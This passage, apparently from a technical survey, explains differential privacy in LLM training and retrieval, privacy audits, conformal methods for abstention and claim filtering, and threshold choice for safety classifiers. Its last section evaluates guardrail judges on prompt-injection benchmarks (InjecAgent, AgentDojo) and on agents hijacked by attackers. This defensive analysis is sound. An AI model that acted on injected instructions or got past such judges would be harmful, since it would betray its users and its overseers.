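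Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model at ε = 8 with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from those that a program marks as correct. Clipping each answer separately would let a problem with eight answers move the total by 8C, so they combined all the answers to a problem and clipped the result once. This made one training problem the protected unit. The private model kept 85% and 90% of the improvement from ordinary training on two mathematics tests, but 45% on a common-sense test, so the loss from private training depends heavily on the task.

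### Answering questions within a privacy budget

Training adds to privacy loss once, but a system that answers questions from private records can add to it with every answer. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant ones to a language model along with the question. To make an answer private, the system can divide those documents into groups, run the model on each group, and choose each word by a noisy vote among the groups, so that one document can change only one vote.

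The privacy losses from separate answers add up, which is known as composition. One system in Zhang's survey reports an ε of about 5 and a δ of 0.001 for each answer. Over 100 answers, these bounds would add up to an ε of about 500 and a δ of 0.1. At that δ, a one-in-ten chance of outright disclosure would still satisfy the definition.

Tighter general bounds on the total ε help only when the ε for each answer is small. Zhang calculates that for 100 answers at ε = 1 each, the best possible general bound is about 83.5, compared with 100 from simple addition, if the total δ may reach one in a million. At ε = 3 or more per answer, the best bound is less than 0.1% below the simple sum. An analysis of how a particular system works might give a lower total, but none of the surveyed systems that set ε answer by answer comes with a published analysis of this kind.

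*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this growth by tracking privacy loss per document instead of per question. Its system, MURAG, gives every document its own privacy budget. A question uses up budget only for documents whose relevance passes a fixed threshold, and the system stops using a document when its remaining budget is too small for another question. A rule that stops the use of data before the privacy loss exceeds a budget is called a privacy filter.

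Suppose every patient record starts with a budget of 10, and each question uses up 5 from every record it matches. A question about dialysis matches records A and B, which leaves each with 5. The next question matches only A, which leaves it with nothing. From then on, the system answers as if A did not exist. B can be used for one more question, and a record that no question has matched still has its full 10. The bound for each record stays at 10 however many questions people ask. The program enforces this rule exactly, just as it enforces a daily transfer cap for each recipient.

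The proof requires a fixed relevance threshold. If the system deducted privacy budget from only the 50 most relevant documents, adding one document could push another out of the 50, so one person's record would affect how much budget was deducted from someone else's. With a fixed threshold, each document passes or fails on its own score. The drawback is that MURAG also deducts budget from documents that pass the threshold but don't make the final selection. A second version, MURAG-ADA, uses part of the budget to choose a threshold for each question.

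Wu and colleagues tested both versions with three language models and sets of 100 to 400 questions, using each document for only one question. At a total ε of 10, the systems usually beat the same models without documents. Counting the privacy loss for each question separately required an ε above 1,000 to do as well. The improvement is large, but an ε of 10 still guarantees little, as the table above shows.

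The documents that people need most are used up first. If each document can serve only one question, Zhang estimates that a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of still being available after about seventy questions, while one relevant to a quarter of them has an even chance of lasting fewer than three. Someone who keeps asking the same question may get a good answer only the first time. Most of the documents in Wu and colleagues' general-knowledge tests were relevant to one or two questions, which suits this design. Doctors asking about the same few patients would use up documents much faster.

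A system can save budget by reusing what it has already released. Any calculation on a private output adds nothing to ε if it doesn't go back to the original data, so MURAG could treat its earlier answers as free source material. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, apply the idea to an assistant that sends a user's medical readings to outside services. If the assistant adds fresh noise to a blood-sugar reading for each of two services, the loss is 2ε. If it adds noise once and sends both services the same result, the loss is ε. When an attacker requested readings 16 times with fresh noise each time, its average error in reconstructing them fell from 21.8% to 6.2%. With stored values, the repeated requests gained it nothing. (These researchers use a variant of differential privacy that gives the strongest protection between similar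 values, so an attacker finds it harder to tell a reading of 95 from one of 96 than from one of 200.)

When a budget runs out, the gate can also substitute harmless text. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Only Pay What You Must Spend*, limit how often their system may use each cluster of documents. If a question's own budget runs out partway through an answer, the system finishes the answer with words from a public model that hasn't seen the documents.

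### Three facts behind a reported ε

Zhang argues that a reported ε means little unless readers also know the protected unit, the number of queries it covers, and what an observer can see. (Zhang also helped to write the MURAG paper, so the survey isn't wholly independent, though it criticises MURAG's evaluation along with the others.)

Privacy guarantees often cover a single document, even when the person at risk is a patient with many. If a patient has twenty records and each has ε = 10, the general bound for the patient is 200. The patient may be better protected than that, but showing it would take a separate proof. δ can grow even faster. For one system with ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 per document, two documents already give a δ of about 2.2, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. A hospital could merge each patient's records into one document, but it would need to know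 which records belong to whom, and the search would then retrieve whole medical histories.

The ε may also cover data that a reader wouldn't expect. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds noise to the scores that a system uses to pick the best of several answers. Its ε protects the people whose preferences trained the scoring model, but not the person asking the question.

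The number of queries matters because three systems can all advertise "ε = 10" and give very different guarantees after 100 answers:

| Where the system spends its budget | Bound for one document after 100 answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On each answer | 1,000 | The bound grows with every answer |
| On each document, which may serve one question | 10 | Popular documents drop out |
| On an artificial collection, made once from the real one | 10 | Details missing from the artificial collection are lost to every answer |

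Showing users the source document behind an answer can undo the privacy guarantee. If the document were not in the collection, the probability of showing it would be zero. The definition therefore limits the probability of showing it when it is in the collection to e^ε × 0 + δ, which is δ, however large ε is. A system that always shows the document would need δ = 1, which gives no privacy protection. Showing a random selection of real documents doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of showing any one of them still can't exceed δ. This is a problem for the many companies that show sources so that users can check the answers.

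The guarantee for answers also assumes that everything else stays hidden, including the list of retired documents and any logs of what the system retrieved.

Even with all three facts, someone still has to choose ε. Zhang found no justification based on real use for the common choice of 10, and concluded that it reflects where the methods start to be useful. A limit chosen that way gives little guidance on how much privacy loss people should accept.

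### Code that did not deliver its ε

Differential privacy relies on proofs about ideal random numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. If the noise could take only multiples of 0.3, a true count of 10 might be published as 10.3 or 10.6, while a true count of 11 might be published as 10.4 or 10.7, but never 10.6. Anyone who sees 10.6 can therefore rule out 11, so no finite ε describes the procedure unless δ is large enough to cover the probability of such outputs. Real computers use much finer steps, but gaps remain. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that all four general-purpose systems then available to the public were vulnerable to this kind of attack, which needed only a few queries.

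The flaw persisted after it was discovered. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to Gaussian noise, including the noise used to train deep-learning models. One remedy is to draw noise from a distribution that a computer can represent exactly, such as the one in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*. Slides from a 2023 conference of USENIX, a computing association, listed the OpenDP library as fixed and another library, Diffprivlib, as having a remedy only for Laplace noise.

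Ordinary programming mistakes can do just as much damage. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, examined a program that trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on the standard images and another 100,000 on the same images plus one they had deliberately mislabelled. They then used each model's error on that image to guess whether the model had been trained on it.

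The guess was "present" for 4,922 of the models that had trained on the image and for 174 of those that hadn't. If ε were 0.21, a test with 174 false positives could make only about 216 correct detections. After allowing for chance, the team concluded that ε was above 2.79. The program had wrongly divided the sensitivity by the batch size, so with batches of 4,096 images it added only about 1/4,096 of the noise it needed. Correcting the mistake made the model significantly less accurate. The team knew of two earlier programs with very similar errors.

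This kind of test, called a privacy audit, can show that a claimed ε is too low, but it can't confirm that the claim is right, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong image or method. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that audits give lower bounds on the privacy loss, while the upper bound has to come from a proof. Audits can also take a lot of computation, although Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim of 0.21 with 99% confidence.

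*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a less demanding way to look for mistakes. The team's tool runs a program on one dataset and records the noisy results. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset but feeds it the same noisy results. Any part of the program that is supposed to depend only on those results should behave identically, so a difference reveals a leak. The tool also checks whether one record changes the program's calculations by more than the declared sensitivity. The team tested 12 open-source libraries, including Diffprivlib and the widely used Opacus, and found 13 violations. They think most errors come from how developers connect the parts rather than from the noise functions themselves.

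A buyer can't find such errors by reading the advertised ε. In March 2025 the US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which arranges the things to check in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into a working system. NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody could re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy doesn't support that claim at any ε above zero, because it limits how much an observer can learn but doesn't reduce it to zero. A vendor with a sound claim should be able to state the protected unit and the number of queries, and to produce the proof and the results of an audit of the code in use.

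### What ε does not cover

Differential privacy limits what people can learn because a record was in the data, but not what they could have learned without that record. Suppose a model learns from thousands of patients that doctors prescribe a certain drug only for epilepsy. Anyone who knows this and sees a neighbour taking the drug can infer that the neighbour has epilepsy, even if the neighbour's record was never in the data. Near and colleagues, in slides about the NIST guidance, treat useful information about the population as something a private analysis should reveal. The neighbour may still feel that their privacy was invaded, but the guarantee doesn't cover this kind of inference at any value of ε.

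The ε of a training run or a document collection also does not cover what a user types. If a user tells the email assistant that "the woman in flat 4 is back on dialysis", the sentence enters the conversation with no noise added. The assistant could then forward it to a stranger, even if its developers had trained the model at ε = 0.1. Protecting the user's words from the company that runs the model is a separate problem with a different observer.

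Companies often use detectors for this purpose, programs that find names, account numbers or medical details and remove or disguise them. A detector can make mistakes, like the judge that checks the email assistant's messages. Anshumaan and colleagues prove their guarantee for the readings the assistant disguises, but they assume that a detector has found every sensitive value. If the detector misses one, the assistant sends it undisguised, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

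Differential privacy gives every record the same bound, including the most unusual one. A detector has a miss rate that people can measure and may be able to limit on average, but limiting the average doesn't protect a person whose details the detector missed.

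## Can accuracy be set as a number?

A developer can choose ε before training a private model, and the training program adds as much noise as that ε requires, but accuracy has no equivalent setting. If a model gets 24% of questions wrong, a guardrail can't correct those answers, because it has no access to the right ones. It can only withhold answers that look doubtful, and either return nothing or pass the question to a person. Statisticians call this abstention. A limit such as "at most 10% wrong" therefore applies only to the answers the system returns, and a system can always meet it by answering nothing.

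### Choosing a threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a general way to choose a threshold that keeps an average error within a limit. Suppose a company wants its system to give wrong answers to at most 10% of the questions people ask. The method works like this:

1. The company collects questions like those its users will ask, runs the model on them, and pays someone to mark each answer right or wrong. These marked answers are the calibration set. Say there are 99.
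2. A program gives each answer a confidence score. For example, it might put the same question to the model ten times and count how often the answers agree.
3. For each possible threshold, the program counts the wrong answers that score at or above it. Users would have seen these.
4. The program adds 1 to the count, divides by 100, and picks the lowest threshold at which the result is at most 10%.
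5. In use, the system gives answers that score at or above the threshold and withholds the rest.

The chosen threshold lets through at most nine of the wrong answers in the calibration set. More generally, each outcome has a "loss", a number for how bad it is. Here the loss is 1 for a wrong answer that gets through and 0 for anything else. With n examples, a worst possible loss of B and a limit of α, the program picks the lowest threshold λ for which

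n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set. The same procedure can set the threshold for a judge that scores harm, with missed violations in place of wrong answers.

The extra 1 in step 4 stands for the next question, whose answer nobody has marked. If someone marked it and added it to the other 99, the program could pick the lowest threshold that let through at most 10 wrong answers in all 100. If the old and new questions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the chance that its answer is wrong and gets through would be at most 10%. Without the mark, the program counts the new answer as wrong and let through. This can raise the threshold but never lower it, and a higher threshold never lets through more wrong answers, so the chance is still at most 10%.

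This proof holds for any model and any score, even a random one, though with random scores the system would be just as likely to withhold a right answer as a wrong one. The calibration set must be large enough, however. With eight examples and no wrong answers, step 4 gives 1/9, or 11%, so the system would have to withhold everything. By the same arithmetic, a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples.

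As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, the guarantee, like Ray's for the personal-data rule, is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, and set a 10% limit on the average share of each polyp's area that the model misses. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, the measured rate was above 10% in about 45% of the splits. A hospital has only one calibration set, and it can't learn from the theorem whether the resulting threshold is too lax.

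### Error per question and error per answer

"At most 10% wrong" can mean two things when a system can decline to answer. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and answers 200, 100 of them incorrectly. It has given wrong answers to 10% of the questions, but half of its answers are wrong. A provider legally required to declare its system's accuracy would need to say which rate it means.

The method above limits the error per question. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to control a gate that can send an answer, withhold it, ask the model for another or pass the case to a person. The guarantee limits the share of all cases in which the gate acts on a false answer. The gate needs marked answers only during calibration. In use, it relies on a score, such as how closely an answer agrees with the model's other attempts at the same question.

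A reader probably cares more about the share of answers that are wrong, which is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. If a system gives ten answers, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes a right one, the error rate rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9. The proof above assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this assumption, their method's expected loss can be close to the worst possible, whatever limit the user chose.

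Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a more demanding test to control the error per answer. The program starts at the strictest threshold and works down. At each threshold, it measures the error among the calibration cases the system would have answered and adds a safety margin in case that error is low by chance. It stops when the total exceeds the limit and keeps the last threshold that passed. If the calibration cases and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source, there is at most a one-in-ten chance that the calibration set yields a threshold whose true error per answer is above the limit.

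The simplest safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For m answered examples and a one-in-ten chance of failure, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2m). With 500 answered examples, it is about 5.5 percentage points, so the measured error must be 4.5% or less to certify a 10% limit. With fewer than 150, the margin exceeds 10 points, so even a measured error of zero can't certify that limit.

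### The least a system must withhold

For some models and limits, a system has to withhold a large share of its answers no matter how anyone chooses the threshold. Kotte gives a formula for the minimum. Let μ be the model's average loss when it answers everything, and α the limit on the average loss among the answers it gives. The worst possible loss is 1. Suppose the system answers a share p of the cases. Those cases contribute at most α × p to the overall average, and the withheld cases would have contributed at most 1 × (1 − p). Together they have to account for all of μ:

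μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the share that the system must withhold:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

The largest model in the study, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, had an average loss of 0.24 on a test of finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The loss is 0 when the model finds exactly the right names and 1 when it finds none of them. For a limit of 0.10, the formula gives 0.14/0.90, so the system must withhold at least 15.6% of the texts. For 1,000 texts, the total loss is 240. Withholding 156 texts that each have a loss of 1 leaves a total loss of 84 across the other 844, an average of just under 0.10. The 3-billion-parameter version had an average loss of 0.42, so the system must withhold at least 35.6% of its texts.

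A real system will usually have to withhold more than the minimum, because the formula assumes the best case, in which the loss is concentrated in complete failures and the score ranks the errors perfectly. If every text had a loss of exactly 0.24, withholding some of them wouldn't improve the average of the rest. If the score carried no information about errors, the answered cases would be as bad as the withheld ones, and the system could meet the limit only by giving no answers. A better model lowers the minimum, while better scores and more calibration data can only bring a system closer to it.

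Kotte calls the algebra elementary, but it is useful because a team can estimate μ from a sample of marked answers before building a gate. If the minimum is 60%, the team needs a better model, a looser limit or many staff to handle the withheld cases.

### Results on six open models

Kotte tested six openly available models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The eight datasets covered finding names in text, extracting details into a structured record, answering short factual questions, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Kotte tried six ways of scoring confidence and four limits, from 5% to 20%, using 60% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing. The paper reported results for all 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit that had enough data.

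A combination counts as "certified" if at least one threshold passes the test. Kotte compared Hoeffding's margin with two alternatives. One, the empirical Bernstein bound, uses a smaller margin when losses vary little and there are enough examples. In the other, a betting test, an imaginary gambler repeatedly bets that the loss is below the limit, and the threshold passes if the gambler's money grows tenfold.

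| Method | Certified, out of 716 | Certified, but over the limit in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 0 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 0 |

The guarantee held up well where it applied. Kotte repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data, and only one certified combination exceeded its limit, in one of the five. But even the best method certified only 80 of the 716 combinations. These included 72 of the 88 whose losses varied least, but only eight of the other 628. Most of those 88 probably came from the record-extraction task, where the average loss was only 3%. Kotte notes that this task used templates, which may have made it unusually easy.

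The hardest dataset consisted of real Google queries. The models' average confidence on it was 81%, but 80% of their answers were wrong. No method certified any combination there, even at the 20% limit. When the limit was loosened to 40%, the best method certified only 28% of the combinations for finding names, 19% for exam questions and 13% for factual questions.

Some scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better than others. On trivia questions, agreement among ten attempts ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 62% for a score based on how strongly the model preferred each word to the next-best one. Agreement was the best score on seven of the eight datasets, but it requires running the model ten more times for every question.

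The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on these tests, so more combinations would pass today. The formula for the minimum doesn't depend on the age of the model.

### When the questions change

Random splits make the calibration and test cases exchangeable by design. Kotte also chose thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, going from news to social media posts, from news to Wikipedia, or from trivia to Google queries. Of these 16 transfers, 14 exceeded the 10% limit. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an average loss of 37% on the social media posts it answered and 44% on the Google queries. In the two transfers that stayed within the limit, almost all answers were withheld.

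The new datasets were hard for these models, with average losses from 40% to 84%, so any system that met the limit would have had to withhold at least 33% to 82% of cases. The old thresholds did not reflect this difficulty, and an answer could score as highly as before but be much more likely to be wrong.

Kotte then tried a rule that adjusts the threshold after every case, and it also exceeded the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers. This is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds, because the rule appears to work backwards. As the paper describes it, the threshold falls when the loss is above the limit, which lets more answers through. Consistent with this, the adaptive version answered at least 90% of cases in half of the transfers, with average losses between 43% and 73%.

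A third method never exceeded the limit. It keeps a running estimate of the error at each threshold, with a safety margin, and gives an answer only while the estimate is within the limit. On easier data it still answered 65% to 97% of the cases. However, it needs feedback on whether every answer was right, including the ones it withheld, so someone would have to keep marking answers that no user sees.

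Kotte proves that this requirement is unavoidable if nothing limits how the data can change. Suppose a system can find out whether an answer is correct only by giving it. The system has no evidence about the new conditions when it gives its first answer, so that answer could be wrong, and the system can rule this out only by never answering.

### Removing doubtful claims from longer answers

A biography or a medical summary contains many claims, so withholding the whole text because of one doubtful date would waste the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove only the doubtful claims. They had GPT-4 write an answer and split it into claims. To score each claim, they had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and count how many contained the claim. The program then deleted every claim that scored below a threshold, and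 GPT-4 joined the remaining ones into a new text.

The method chooses the threshold using a set of answers whose claims someone has marked as true or false. For each answer, it finds the lowest threshold at which all the false claims are removed and above which they stay removed. With 25 marked answers and a target of 80%, it uses the 21st lowest of these thresholds. If a new answer is exchangeable with the marked ones, its own threshold is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the order, so the chosen threshold is high enough for it with a probability of at least 21/26, or about 81%. The guarantee is that, on average, the whole remaining text contains no false claim in at least 80% of cases.

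On short biographies, fewer than a third of GPT-4's original answers were free of false claims. The filter raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On Google queries it raised the share by about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of the claims, and on mathematics problems by about as much by removing a tenth. These figures come from only 50 answers per dataset. When the researchers repeatedly split the answers in half for calibration and testing, the share free of false claims had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each test used just 25 answers.

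Deleting claims leaves a text that is less specific, but whose remaining claims are more likely to be true. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a sentence about award nominations but kept the account of his career, which seems a good trade. GPT-4's answer about "John Estes" listed four people of that name, and the filter kept only a blues guitarist. Everything left may be true, but it doesn't help a reader who wanted the American football player.

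In mathematics, later steps depend on earlier ones, so deleting the second step of a solution can leave the third without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) maps which claims depend on which, so that the filtered answer still makes sense as an argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this method assumes someone knows the true dependencies, information that may not exist in practice.

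Rewriting the filtered text can also introduce errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof for the merged text assumes that GPT-4 neither adds nor drops a claim when it joins the pieces. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, warn that using a language model for this step can introduce new false claims, and their method avoids deletion. The model writes several complete answers, and another model rates each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The program multiplies the ratings to score the whole answer, so five claims rated 0.95 give a score of 0.77. The system then chooses among the answers that score above a calibrated threshold, and it can always abstain. In the team's own tests on biographies and mathematics problems, the method met the same limits as deletion and produced more useful answers.

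### Who decides which claims are true

All these methods depend on someone marking the calibration answers correctly. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in labels that earlier studies had collected from paid online workers, so they marked the claims themselves using Google searches. They sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted the factual ones as correct, along with subjective ones such as "She was a charming host".

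Marking claims by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models for it. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters the claims that models make about images. Its strongest score is the probability that the same model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its claim is true. GPT-5.4 marked the calibration claims for two of the three tasks. One person checked 372 of the marks and agreed with 86%.

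The 14% disagreement is larger than the 10% limit the researchers were aiming for. Some of the disagreements may be the person's mistakes, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Even so, the theorem limits how often GPT-5.4 would call claims false, which could differ by several percentage points from how often they are false.

The number in the guarantee can also be looser than the one the user set. The program in *IntroConformal* may compare up to 20,000 thresholds, and with that many, some will pass by luck. Atabuzzaman and colleagues calculate that testing each threshold at 10% gives a joint guarantee of only 17%. Like Mohri and Hashimoto, they also count an answer as free of error if the filter has removed every claim in it. Reports of the error rate should therefore include the share of claims the filter kept.

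### An average can hide a badly served group

Even with perfect labels, a limit on the average error rate does not ensure that each group of users gets that level of accuracy. Suppose a clinic's assistant answers 900 questions in English and 100 in Tamil. If it gets 45 of the English answers and 55 of the Tamil ones wrong, its overall error rate is 10%, but it is 5% for English speakers and 55% for Tamil speakers. A group that makes up 5% of the cases could get only wrong answers without pushing the average over a 10% limit.

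The clinic could choose a separate threshold for each language, but it would then need enough marked answers in each. For a 10% limit, the simple method needs at least nine marked answers per group before the system can answer anything, and Kotte's test with Hoeffding's margin needs at least 150 per group from questions the system would answer. The program also has to know which group each new question belongs to. If the clinic also wants the limit to hold for narrower groups, such as elderly Tamil speakers with kidney disease, the number of groups grows much faster than the number of marked answers.

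*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes another approach for models that predict a quantity, such as a patient's length of stay. It adds a correction for each group to the prediction and derives a condition on the average error within every group. Errors in this average are signed, so a prediction that is two days too long cancels out one that is two days too short. The condition therefore addresses bias against a group, but individual predictions can still be far off.

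Service can also be unequal when error rates are equal. If the clinic applies the 10% limit to Tamil answers separately, the minimum abstention rate is (0.55 − 0.10)/0.90, or 50%. Tamil speakers would have to wait for a person at least half the time, while English speakers might never wait. That may well be better than giving Tamil speakers wrong medical advice, but the clinic would need to hire Tamil-speaking staff, and it couldn't learn this from an overall accuracy figure.

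### Must a language model make things up?

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that for one kind of fact and one kind of model, the rate of false statements can't fall below a certain level, even if the training data contain no errors. Training therefore can't stop such models from making some false statements about such facts, which leaves a gate with statements to withhold.

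The facts have to be arbitrary, meaning that no rule can be used to work them out. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence saying that someone named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The model also has to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Similarly, a language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the probabilities it gives to pieces of information match how often they occur in real text. This kind of calibration is unrelated to calibration sets.

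If half of the lunches in the training text appear only once, then by the Good-Turing estimate, about half of the lunches in future text will be ones the training text didn't mention. A calibrated model has to produce unmentioned lunches about that often. But it can't distinguish the ones that happened from the ones that didn't, and the possible false lunches vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all the new lunches it describes will be false.

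In its simplest form, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

false-statement rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, half of the facts seen once, a million possible falsehoods for every true fact and perfect calibration, the lower bound is about 49%.

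The proof also assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, and that the model writes without a prompt. A "regularity" condition requires the unseen statements to be, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), which adds further lower bounds, notes that one version of the result becomes vacuous when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. The theorem also does not explain why models have made arithmetic errors or invented references to articles that the training text mentions many times.

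Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. The bound applies to a model that imitates its training text, and companies train their models further after that stage. This can reduce false statements but make the model less calibrated, which is consistent with the formula because the lower bound falls as miscalibration rises. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to every question about strangers' lunches makes no false statements about them. Ordinary text rarely contains such replies, so the model is badly calibrated in this sense, but few users would mind.

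A gate can also withhold made-up statements about lunches. The theorem doesn't limit what a gate can achieve, because it concerns only what the model writes, but the formula for minimum abstention does. If 49% of a model's statements about lunches were false, a system with a 10% limit on error per answer would have to withhold at least 43% of all the statements. If someone kept a reliable record of who ate what, the system could look up the answer instead.

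## How is the threshold of a safety classifier chosen?

A safety classifier is a judge trained to recognise harmful requests or replies. Developers can choose its threshold from labelled violations with conformal risk control, which the last section used to limit wrong answers. They can also choose it by the share of ordinary traffic they are willing to block.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose a judge gives only four scores, and a developer has counted how often violations and permitted requests receive each one.

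| Score | Share of violations | Share of permitted requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| 60 | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| 30 | 8% | 23% | 0.35 |
| 0 | 2% | 70% | 0.03 |

With the threshold at 90, the gate misses 40% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted requests. At 60 it misses 10% and wrongly blocks 7%, and at 30 it misses 2% and wrongly blocks 30%. Plotting the false-block rate against the miss rate for every threshold gives the judge's trade-off curve, a version of the ROC curve.

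The higher the ratio in the last column, the fewer false blocks the gate makes for each violation it catches at that score. If the limit on misses is 5%, the gate makes the fewest false blocks by blocking every request that scores 90 or 60, which catches 90% of violations, and a random five in eight of those that score 30, which catches another 5%. The false-block rate is 1% + 6% + 5/8 × 23%, or about 21%. Any other rule with the same miss rate would wrongly block more people, because it would let through some requests with a high ratio and block more of those with a low one.

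Among all rules that use the same information, blocking in order of this ratio gives the lowest possible false-block rate for any chosen miss rate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933, and Ray applies it to guardrails.

A plain threshold achieves this only if a higher score always means a higher ratio. Ray's software records a score of 50 when it can't read a judge's reply. If attackers' messages often produced unreadable replies, a 50 could be stronger evidence of a violation than a 60, and the best rule would block messages scoring 50 before those scoring 60.

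Developers often summarise the curve as the AUC, the chance that the judge ranks a random violation above a random permitted case. But two judges with the same AUC can perform very differently at the point on the curve where someone wants to use them. On InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on agents, two of Ray's judges, with 9 billion and 70 billion parameters, both had an AUC of 0.92. When misses were limited to 10%, the smaller one wrongly blocked 56% of permitted instructions and the larger one 25%. Both figures are rough because there were only 17 permitted instructions. Still, the false-block rate at the miss rate a buyer needs would be more useful to them than the AUC.

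A gate needs more information to improve on the best curve for a given score. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo and showed each to a judge twice. In one version the instruction behind the call came from the user, and in the other the same words came from an untrusted source, which made the call unauthorised. The calls were identical, so a judge that read only the call could do no better than chance. When the judges could see the source, only the largest made much use of it. This model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and a 0.5-billion-parameter model in none, with ties in all their other pairs.

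A second judge also adds information, unless it is a copy of the same model. Suppose two judges each have a 5% miss rate and a 0.5% false-block rate, and the gate blocks a request when either one flags it. The combined miss rate is then between 0% and 5%, and the combined false-block rate is between 0.5% and 1%, depending on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

### When violations are rare

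If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a judge with a 5% miss rate and a 0.5% false-block rate blocks 95 of them, along with about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. For half of its blocks to be correct at the same miss rate, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

Whether 95 correct blocks are worth 5,000 false ones depends on how bad each mistake is. If a missed violation is judged 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the gate should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful, which is the one-step case of a rule that Ray derives. Since only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the gate should block a request only if its score is more than about ten times as common among violations as among permitted requests. In the table above, it would block scores in the 90s, with a ratio of 60, and let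 through scores in the 60s, with a ratio of 5. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad, it would block scores in the 60s too.

The calculation also works backwards, from a threshold to how bad the developer considers a miss relative to a false block. At this level of rarity, a developer who sets the threshold at 90 is treating a miss as between about 170 and 2,000 times as bad. Choosing a threshold commits a developer to a range for this ratio, even though most people would find it hard to name a number.

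Because harmful requests are rare, false blocks are much easier to measure than misses. In the example, the gate blocks 5,095 requests in a million, or 0.51%, which is almost the same as its false-block rate. A company can therefore estimate the false-block rate by counting all blocks, without reading the requests. But if the judge missed all 100 harmful requests, the count would fall only to 5,000, and nobody would notice.

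### Errors over many steps

An agent may take dozens of actions in a single task, and the gate can make a mistake on each of them. If the gate misses 1% of violations, its misses are independent, and the agent breaks a rule at each of 50 steps, the chance that at least one violation gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This is an extreme case, perhaps an agent that an attacker has taken over. If each step has only a 1% chance of being a violation, that chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

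False blocks accumulate in the same way. At a false-block rate of 0.5% per step, the gate would interrupt about 22% of 50-step tasks that contained no violation.

The simplest way to keep the chance of any miss below 5% is to divide the limit by the number of steps, which gives 0.1% per step. This works even if the misses are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Assuming independence would raise the allowance only to 0.103%.

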